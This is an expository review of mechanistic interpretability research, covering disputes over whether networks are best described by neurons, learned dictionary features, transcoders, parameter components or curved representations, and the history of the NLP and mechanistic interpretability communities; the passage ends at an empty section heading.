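# Publication Incentives and Incompatible Ontologies in Interpretability Research

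## What interpretability studies and why its units of analysis are disputed

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does, often by examining the numbers inside it. Developers design the training process, but training determines what the network computes, and nobody writes down how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour. The phrase also names a research community, and the two senses do not always coincide. Practitioners disagree about which parts to divide a network into before explaining it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open problem whether researchers should expect one correct description of a mechanism or accept several.

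### Two explanations of one sum

Addition is a simple example. GPT-J, a freely available language model, correctly answers about four in five sums of two numbers below 100, and two teams have explained how it does this.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in GPT-J and three other models. A neuron is one of the hundreds of thousands of small units in such a network, and it produces a single number for each position in the input. In Llama3-8B, the model the team examined most closely, only roughly 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were needed for correct answers, and most of these followed a crude rule. One of them responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each slightly raise the score of 158, and these increases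 add up. The team matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules of this sort. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm.

Four months later Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, both of which the first team had also examined, and a close relative of Llama3-8B. They started with the overall pattern of numbers in the network and examined individual neurons last. On their account, the network represents a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and the pair cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these trace a generalised helix. As a grows, it moves along a line and round four circles at once, and its place on the T = 10 circle gives its last digit. They propose that the network adds b by turning each circle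 onward by b's angle, like the hand of a clock. When they replaced GPT-J's real internal numbers for a with the helix's approximation, this restored about 86 per cent as much of the correct answer's score as the real numbers did. They could not isolate the turning step itself, though they suspect that it relies on identities such as cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). They concluded that language models do learn a mathematical algorithm.

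The two papers' main claims about the same two networks contradict each other, but their more detailed claims are more compatible. Nikankin and colleagues treat periodic patterns of this kind as one part of a more complex mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one method in an ensemble. Other researchers have still tended to treat the accounts as rivals. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts the literature into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, and in July 2026 *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* still listed geometric representations, symbolic pattern matching and a pair of parallel pathways as alternatives to heuristic neurons.

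### Neurons, features and circuits

The arithmetic inside a network leaves room for both kinds of unit. A neuron takes a list of numbers h from the previous stage, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function σ:

n = σ(w·h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, which then stay fixed. The result n, the neuron's activation, changes with every input. Each neuron also has a list of outgoing weights v, and the layer's output is the sum n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … over all its neurons. In GPT-J, this sum is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it is also a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Nikankin and colleagues catalogued the terms of the sum, while Kantamneni and Tegmark mapped the space that contains the sums.

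A feature is a property of the input that a network is said to represent. Researchers often identify it with a direction in the network's activation space, but definitions vary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, defines features as units of representation that cannot be split further. It calls the notion "central yet elusive" and the field pre-paradigmatic. Barez and colleagues accept any geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and affects its expression, so a curve or a helix can qualify.

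A circuit is a part of a network that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. The nodes may be neurons, features or whole layers, so two circuits for the same behaviour can have no nodes in common.

Researchers study any of these parts by observing or intervening. They can record activations on many inputs and look for a pattern, for instance by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from the activations. They can also change an activation and see how the output changes. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, could run the prompt "21 + 17 =", store the activations, then run "226 − 68 =" and replace one component's activation at a time with its stored value. If a replacement moved the answer away from 158 and towards 38, that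 would show that the component affects the answer.

Observing what information a model's activations contain can mislead researchers about what the model uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on BERT, an early Google language model. Probes could extract a word's part of speech from BERT's activations, but the model predicted text almost as well after the experimenters removed that information, so it had been making little use of it.

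### Three ways for explanations to differ

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, divides reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what each component does, and validating the descriptions. The dispute over units starts with decomposition, where Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". Anyone who answers this question commits to an ontology, meaning a set of claims about what kinds of things make up a network and how they relate.

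*Causality is Key* distinguishes a stronger and a weaker form of such claims. The stronger is "ontological faithfulness", where an explanation names the parts that are really there, and the weaker is "instrumental adequacy", where interventions on the named parts reliably have the predicted effects. The paper argues that much research implies the stronger claim but demonstrates only the weaker one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes the stronger claim in its definition of the field by requiring explanations to be "ontic", meaning that they consist of real entities. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats it as an open question whether researchers should look for a single correct decomposition.

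Explanations in different vocabularies do not always disagree, since they sometimes use different names for the same thing. "Hidden state" and "residual stream" both refer to the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, and Kantamneni and Tegmark give both names in a single sentence. The two names may confuse newcomers, but the choice between them does not affect any claim about the network.

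In other cases, the descriptions differ in substance but can be translated into each other. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their employer Anthropic, decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the current line already holds. In one description, ten features represent the count, each active over a range of values. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. In the other description, the count is a position along a single curve that winds through six dimensions. The researchers reconstructed the activations from the ten features alone and got a close match to the curve, so either description can be recovered from the other with a small error. They call the two "dual lenses on the same underlying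 object". The translation took a lot of researchers' time, and they warn that it gets hard for concepts less tidy than a count.

Sometimes two claims about a model cannot both be true. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that the model represents months on a circle, which suggested that it finds the answer by moving round a cycle of twelve. Alternatively, it could add 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 into February. Only the second account involves the number 14, so the researchers copied activations from month questions into plain addition prompts and recorded the output. In over 60 per cent of cases the model produced the predicted sum (14 or 114 in this example), and it never produced a month. Two questions that both lead to September, one through a sum of 9 and the other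 through 21, gave different numbers, which also supports ordinary addition over the cycle.

Strictly speaking, only a conflict like the one over months is an incompatibility. By that standard, many ontologies are compatible as long as their supporters claim only that their units are useful, because interventions on neurons and interventions on curves can both work. They become incompatible when each side claims that only its own units are real. Translatable descriptions cause a more practical problem. Until someone translates them, nobody knows whether two results confirm each other, conflict, or concern different things, so readers can't combine them.

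The two accounts of addition were in that position until fifteen months after the helix paper, when the same study by Feucht and colleagues partly translated neurons into geometry. It found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that are used for addition across all the study's tasks. These neurons fall into clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for one of the circles. For example, a neuron whose activation pattern repeats each time the sum increases by 10 contributes to the circle with T = 10. This translation covers one layer of one model, whereas the heuristics catalogue covers thousands of neurons. It also leaves open whether such clusters count as an "algorithm", which depends partly on how the word is defined.

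### An explanation from incentives, and two rivals

One explanation for the number of coexisting ontologies lies in the conditions under which researchers work and publish. It runs in four steps:

1. A researcher earns more credit for a new method, concept or result than for testing or reusing an old one, and so has a reason to propose new units.
2. The field lacks shared tests strict enough to eliminate an account, so older proposals survive beside newer ones.
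3. Groups build tools around their own units, and anyone who wants to compare accounts must learn or rebuild another group's tools, so few people do.
4. Ontologies therefore accumulate faster than researchers discard or translate them.

Some evidence supports the middle of this chain. Barez and colleagues report that the field has no widely accepted standards for evaluation, and that different families of method optimise for different scores, which makes their reported improvements hard to compare. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability methods must start to produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims. Evidence for the outcome comes from a survey in *Position* (2026), a paper on explainable AI in general, which drew 34 responses that named 40 distinct methods. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because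 the sample is small and a method is not an ontology. The 16 techniques that respondents named for scoring the importance of inputs, for example, could all rest on one view of what a network is.

A more telling example is the choice of neuron baseline in research on circuits. Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders because researchers believe raw neurons are too tangled to interpret. These are second networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few items from a large dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested that belief on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier studies had taken their neuron baseline from the layer's summed output. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. With a better method for scoring importance, some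 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, about as compactly as the learned dictionary did. They note that recent circuits work had not used these activations as a baseline. The omission fits the incentive explanation but does not establish the motive, because researchers also had a respectable reason to look elsewhere in the evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

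If incentives are the main cause, running comparisons like these should settle many disputes, and the number of competing ontologies should fall in any field that starts to reward replication or agrees on a benchmark.

The first rival explanation is that, whatever researchers' motives, the evidence does not determine which units are right, a problem statisticians call a failure of identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested for this in multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of network, using strict causal criteria. It found many different circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any one circuit. Real models add a further difficulty. It follows from the three-step scheme of Sharkey and colleagues that when a description fails validation, either the description or the decomposition it is based on may be wrong,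 and the failure alone does not show which.

Not every unresolved dispute is of this sort, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes non-identifiability from estimation error, poorly fitting explanations, and measurements of something other than what researchers claim to measure. Better research habits could prevent much of the estimation error and many of the mismatched claims, which suggests that incentives contribute to them. Those habits would not remove non-identifiability. Evidence for it would be a tie that persists under good conditions, where one team with full access to a small network applies demanding tests and still ends up with several accounts. Researchers could then use a benchmark to detect the tie, but not to choose between the accounts.

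The second rival view is that a young field benefits from keeping many ontologies. The Stanford researcher Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), wants interpretability to continue in the same "creative, chaotic way", although he also asks for deeper theory. The line-breaking study gives his view some support. Gurnee and colleagues first used only probes and interventions and made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. Dictionary features revealed those quantities, and the geometric view then simplified what the features had broken into many pieces. Neither ontology would have been enough alone. However, a single team did all of this with both sets of tools available, which is also what one would expect if the effort of using other people's tools is what usually prevents translation between ontologies.

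If variety in ontologies is useful, later accounts should absorb earlier ones. Barez and colleagues describe a sequence that fits this pattern, in research on small networks trained to carry out the operations of mathematical groups. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one explanation in 2023, Stander and colleagues called it incomplete and offered another in 2024, and Wu and colleagues presented a framework that covers both in 2025. The number of ontologies in a single year cannot decide between this benign view and novelty pressure, since both predict many ontologies in a young field. They differ on what happens to the older ones. On the benign view, researchers merge or drop them as results come in, with no change in how the field awards credit, so a run of ontologies that nobody merges or abandons would count against it.

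## What each approach says a network is made of

Researchers can merge two ontologies, or drop one, only if each is precise enough to test. They currently use seven kinds of unit: neurons, the features of sparse autoencoders, the features of transcoders, parameter components, the variables of causal models, directions found by probes, and curved shapes in activation space. Each has a definition, a procedure for finding examples, and possible results that would count against it.

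### Neurons

The architecture fixes where the neurons are, so the researcher's task is to describe them. This usually means collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and looking for what those inputs have in common.

The formula n = σ(w·h + b) describes an older design. In many current language models a neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them:

n = σ(w·h) × (u·h)

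The factor σ(w·h) works as a gate. The other factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can be strongly active with either sign. Researchers call these its two poles and often describe them separately. At either pole, the neuron adds a multiple of the same fixed vector, its outgoing weights, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

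In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) name three possible findings that would show neurons are the wrong unit. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role in the computation, they might take extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description, or no description might predict when and how strongly they fire.

Many researchers stopped treating neurons as the basic units of a network because they kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Some writers use the two terms interchangeably. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, defines "neuronal superposition" as a neuron activating on many unrelated concepts, which most of the field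 would call polysemanticity. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two and gives three ways for a neuron to be polysemantic without superposition. In one, the network has no more features than neurons, and the feature directions are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore weak evidence for superposition.

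### Features that a second network learns

A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for features that do not line up with neurons. It takes an activation x and computes a strength fᵢ, zero or greater, for each entry in a dictionary of directions dᵢ. It then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant. Training adjusts the strengths and the directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

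The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two. Some later versions limit the number of active entries directly.

The dictionary usually has more entries than the activation has numbers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind test, a human evaluator rated the features much more interpretable than the neurons.

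This objective does not depend on what the rest of the network does with the activation. Sparsity is an assumption about what features are like, and researchers have to defend it separately. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, defend it by citing recent evidence that networks overlay concepts linearly. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, disputes that assumption and proposes that the same activations also carry information about how features combine, which a sum of separate features misses. A more basic worry is that sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, so a readable dictionary does not prove that training put those features there. Better evidence would be that changing a feature alters the output as its description predicts,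 and that a random network gives no comparable result.

A transcoder has a similar objective but a different target. Its input is what enters an MLP layer, the kind of layer that contains the neurons, and it learns to predict what comes out:

‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

A transcoder's features describe a step of the computation, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder's features describe a state. Researchers can replace a model's layers with transcoders and then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the active features, and each edge carries an estimate of how much one feature contributed to another. Attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, need additional methods. nuppal uses three transcoder designs to replace all of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and typically finds about 10 to 20 active features per token in the part that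 determines where attention goes.

A transcoder can match a layer's output without computing it the same way. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing a feature's direction in that model and checking whether later features change as the graph predicts; if they don't, the graph describes only the replacement model.

### One activation, two descriptions

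A layer with two neurons is enough to show how these accounts can disagree about the number of active units and agree about the activation. Suppose that on some input the neurons' activations are −0.5 and 0.87, and that a dictionary for the layer holds three directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

In the neuron account, two units are active, with values of −0.5 and 0.87. In the dictionary account, only d₂ is active, with a strength of 1. Both accounts reproduce the activation exactly, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish them.

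The sparsity penalty is lower for the dictionary here, at 1 compared with 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 for the neurons, but that depends on the activation. For (0, 1), one neuron is enough, while the dictionary needs about 1.15 of d₂ and 0.58 of d₁. To find out which description is more compact overall, researchers would have to record the layer's activations on many inputs. The dictionary is more compact if the activations cluster along three rays, but not if they spread over the whole plane.

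Adding up the dictionary entries, each multiplied by its strength, always gives the neurons' activations. But the activations alone do not determine the strengths. The three directions sum to zero, so strengths of 1, 2 and 1 give the same point as 0, 1 and 0. Only the preference for sparsity selects a single answer.

Compactness describes the data, though, so it can't settle a dispute about the computation. For that, a researcher has to look at how later neurons use n₁ and n₂. Suppose one of them computes −0.5n₁ + 0.87n₂, which measures how far the activation points along d₂. The result is 1 when d₂ is active and about −0.5 when d₁ or d₃ is active instead. If the neuron then sets negative values to zero, as many do, it responds to d₂ alone. Two more neurons of this kind could detect d₁ and d₃. The network would then be using three features stored in two neurons, which is a small example of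 superposition.

Silencing the original neurons one at a time gives further evidence for the dictionary account, which predicts that both changes will weaken the same behaviour by different amounts. With n₁ at zero, the later neuron receives 0.76 instead of 1, and with n₂ at zero it receives 0.25. If later neurons instead used n₁ and n₂ separately, for different purposes, silencing each would damage a different behaviour, and nothing in the network would respond specifically to the combination. d₂ would then be a correct summary of the activation but not a unit of the computation.

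### Weights, variables, directions and curves

Parameter decomposition divides the weights and leaves the activations whole. If θ stands for all of a network's weights, the researcher looks for components such that

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and imposes three conditions. The components must be faithful, in the narrow sense that they add up to the original weights. They must be minimal, so that as few as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input. And each must be simple, which usually means that it involves few layers and a matrix of low rank.

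A small matrix shows how a component can span several neurons. Suppose a layer turns (x, y) into (3x + y, x + 3y). Its two neurons compute 3x + y and x + 3y. The layer can also be written as the sum of two components, one that gives (2x + 2y, 2x + 2y) and another that gives (x − y, y − x). On the input (1, 1), the output (4, 4) comes entirely from the first component, because the second gives zero. On (1, −1), the output (2, −2) comes entirely from the second. If the network meets only inputs like these, it needs just one component for each input, although both neurons are always active. The decomposition would fail if removing supposedly idle components changed the output. Researchers should also try removing them partially and in different combinations, because components that cancel each other out can appear idle.

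Causal abstraction starts with a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. The researcher writes this as a small causal model with a few variables, and defines a map τ from states of the network to values of those variables. The model is a correct abstraction if intervening on the network and then applying τ gives the same result as applying τ first and then making the matching intervention on the model. For sums of three numbers, the model might first compute S = a + b and then S + c. To test it, a researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 4, replaces the state of the part thought to hold S with its state from a run on 5 + 3 + 9, and reads the answer. The model predicts 8 + 4 = 12. If many such swaps gave answers the model didn't predict, they would refute either the model or the proposed location of S.

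In causal abstraction, the location matched to part of an algorithm can be a neuron, a direction or a large set of activations, and researchers often search for it by training a rotation of the activation space. Causal abstraction is therefore more a way to give any of the other units a role in an algorithm than a rival to them. But a map that is too flexible can do the calculation itself, and a successful match would then provide little evidence about the network.

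A linear probe computes w·x + b from the activation x and predicts one label, such as "true statement", when the result is positive. The unit is the direction w. A claim that the model uses w also requires evidence from an intervention along w, as the BERT experiment showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists probes among the methods that can appear to succeed on random networks, so an untrained copy of the model is a useful control.

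Some quantities need more than one direction. In a curved representation, the unit is a set of points x = g(t), where t is the quantity and g traces a shape, such as the helix in the trigonometric account of addition. To find the shape, researchers often average the activations for each value of t, reduce the averages to a few dimensions and fit a curve. The shape is a real multidimensional unit only if no change of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Interventions can also test the geometry. If a model stores months on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from January to July is the centre, which represents no month, while the points halfway round the edge represent April and October. If the model behaves just as sensibly at the centre as on the edge, it is not using the circle.

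### The dispute over whether neurons need untangling

For several years superposition was the main reason to prefer learned features to neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that the early evidence for it was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, had helped produce that evidence. It came from InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014, in which one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata and Chris Olah had also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

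Cammarata now interprets both cases differently. The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026) describes the experiments in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Researchers had identified the cat-and-car neuron's role partly from synthetic images that an algorithm optimised to excite it. Because the training data contained so many animals, fragments of fur and whiskers appeared in those images. Cammarata kept the optimisation closer to the activations that real images produce, and also examined what drove the neuron negative. V-shaped outlines, including those of foxes' faces, flames and the fronts of cars, excited it, while round shapes drove it negative. For the car circuit, he traced signals and silenced connections, and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. On his account, no later neuron recovers the car signal from their combined activity.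 The old interpretation requires such a neuron, so it is incompatible with his.

In a more demanding experiment, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If superposition is right, a network with so little space should pack unrelated features into the same neurons. According to Cammarata, all ten neurons were interpretable and responded to a wider range of features. One neuron, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. He also modernised the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. He attributes the earlier difficulty to design faults that made deep layers learn badly, and to weak tools.

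*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), an earlier study of the same network, gives evidence for the opposite view. It applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones. It also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. 高, by contrast, reports Cammarata's finding that sparse-autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. The additional curve detectors are not necessarily a serious problem for his view. A curve at an intermediate angle could be a separate feature, a partial response in two neighbouring neurons, or a position on a continuous range of angles, and it may well be possible to translate between these descriptions. Researchers can measure whether the dictionary makes responses narrower or broader, and a shared definition of breadth would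 help.

For language models, Cammarata relies on an audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one thing, and especially on a pattern he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's job grows new branches. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". With enough imagination, a reader could connect almost any two inputs by a chain like that. The idea can be tested by checking whether the links appear in order during training, and Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow in this way.

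Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, followed on 10 November with a more systematic study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token of text to a few of many sub-networks. The team checked neurons against its three possible grounds for rejection:

- When it silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the experts on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.
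- It grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits that they took part in. Most neurons had a single group, or one that far outweighed the others in its effects.
- AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. From these descriptions, a second model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Simulated activations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from silencing the neuron.

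The team accepts that some neurons are truly polysemantic. Its results are good evidence that neurons are usable units. They are weaker evidence against learned features, because a dictionary entry could also be sparse, describable and predictable. Random text is an easy contrast, so the simulation result is stronger evidence than the 95 per cent figure.

Support has also come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, judged neurons by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic because these inputs are unrelated, but its effect on the output is the same. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of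 the time or less. Some of the argument over polysemanticity thus depends on whether a researcher describes a neuron by its inputs or its output.

The replies to Cammarata's essay came within days, before the November papers. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, gives three of them. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models and that the essay misleads the public about this. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. He also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely, according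 to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

The November study partly answers Potts's complaint about evidence, but not Hilton's, which concerns a different quantity. Someone could label 90 per cent of a machine's parts and still have almost no idea how they work together, and Cammarata himself says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A neuron-level explanation of one prediction may therefore have more parts to connect as models grow.

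inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The group has not yet run that check on Goodfire's model and doubts that the result carries over. Another forum reply, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used, and whether the descriptions would still hold for gibberish, for attempts to break a model's safeguards, or for patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself.

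Better testing could have settled the dispute over InceptionV1 early, because the network is public and the question of whether later neurons read the car signal from the dog neurons has a definite answer. Yet the published case for hidden features in that network rested on one circuit, the only one Cammarata says he ever saw, and the reversal took six years. That fits the view that researchers get too little credit for rechecking old results, although better tools also made the recheck easier. The language-model dispute is harder to settle because both sides can be right that their units are legible and still disagree about which units later layers use.

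The table sorts the main pairs of approaches by how they differ. Several pairs have more than one entry, because a translation between two descriptions does not show which one the network uses.

| Pair | Difference in words | Translation | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and steering vectors | Yes, for a neuron's output: both add a multiple of a fixed direction | Not needed | None, unless someone denies that the neuron's gate matters |
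| Sparse-autoencoder features and probe directions | Yes, where both methods find the same direction | Compare the two directions | When they differ and each side claims that the model uses its own |
| Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features | No | Exact from features to neurons if reconstruction is perfect; the reverse needs a sparsity rule | When each side claims that later layers read its units |
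| Sparse-autoencoder features and transcoder features | Often share the name "feature" | Partial: a state against a step of computation | When a transcoder takes a route that the model does not |
| Sparse-autoencoder features and curves | No | Close for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | When someone claims that every feature is a single direction |
| Neurons and curves | No | Partial, for addition in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B | When each side claims to have the whole algorithm |
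| Neurons and parameter components | No | Both can divide the same weights | When removing idle components favours one division |
| Causal variables and any other unit | No | The map τ is the translation | When two causal models predict different results, as with the months |
| Superposition and recursive generalisation in InceptionV1 | No | None | Yes: either later neurons read the hidden car or they do not |

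## The historical record: two research communities and their vocabularies

Some of the field's differences in vocabulary began as differences between two groups of researchers. One came from natural language processing (NLP). The other started with image recognition, called its work "mechanistic interpretability", and kept the name when it moved to language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the two groups came to study the same models with different words and in different places. Both authors come from NLP, and much of their evidence of friction consists of social media posts by NLP researchers, but the dates of the papers and workshops are public record.

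### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found researchers using "mechanistic interpretability" for four things:

- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research that describes a network's internals, including its activations or weights
- research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

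Suppose an NLP group outside the mechanistic community trains a probe on a model's activations and never intervenes on the model. Whether this work counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on the definition. It counts if the term covers any work that describes a model's internals, but not if the work must identify a causal mechanism or come from the mechanistic community.

Induction heads are a standard example of a causal mechanism. Given the text "ABABA", a language model predicts "B". To do this, some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, search for an earlier A, and others attend to whatever came after it. Some researchers would restrict the term further, to work that traces a complete causal path from input to output. The work on induction heads would not qualify, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern or turns what the heads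 find into a prediction.

In practice, people often use "mechanistic" in its social sense. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, posted in 2024 that the distinction between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social networks.

### From images to text

NLP researchers were publishing studies of linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, gave interpretability its own track. By then they had trained probes, mapped attention, linked single neurons to sentiment and syntax, and debated whether these correlations revealed anything about causes.

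In March 2020 a team at OpenAI began the Circuits thread, a series of online articles about image-recognition networks. The opening essay, *Zoom In* (2020) by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, argued that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a model's answer. Saliency maps were the dominant interpretability method in computer vision, but they faced growing scepticism.

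The new approach departed from earlier work in computer vision, where researchers also had little exposure to NLP research. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

Members of the Circuits team then moved to Anthropic and began publishing on language models in December 2021. Their approach to these models continued what NLP researchers were already doing, but Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the work on induction heads as an advance, since earlier studies had mostly described attention heads one at a time.

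The people who joined this work often came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning. Many were worried that language models posed an existential risk and hoped that understanding them would reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all, because interpretability results might help others build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that its members may have taken the absence of NLP researchers from the forums as a lack of interest.

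### Activation patching and the ROME paper

At the end of 2022, Neel Nanda wrote a long glossary of the community's terms, which he found scattered across many papers. He hoped the glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer* (Nanda, 2022), would become a canonical source. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that it avoids a strict definition of the field. Nanda wrote instead that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

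This led to an inconsistency in how Nanda classified work on activation patching, the usual name for swapping in a stored activation from another run, as in the arithmetic example of 226 − 68. He counted the technique as mechanistic and credited it to the 2022 ROME paper, which used it to edit a language model, but he counted the paper itself as non-mechanistic. The credit was also misplaced, since two other groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the outcome "incongruent ontologies".

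However, they mean ontologies of research, not of networks. Nanda's sorting doesn't imply any disagreement with the ROME team about what a model contains or what patching does to it. The example is good evidence that social boundaries shaped how researchers classified methods, but only indirect evidence about the dispute over neurons and features.

Researchers who don't read a literature also miss its warnings. By 2019 NLP researchers had found that, without careful experimental design, many probing methods appeared to extract more information from random embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) than from trained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* later raised a similar problem about sparse autoencoders and random networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the old criticisms of probes, including the lack of causal evidence, also apply to sparse autoencoders.

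### Complaints of reinvention

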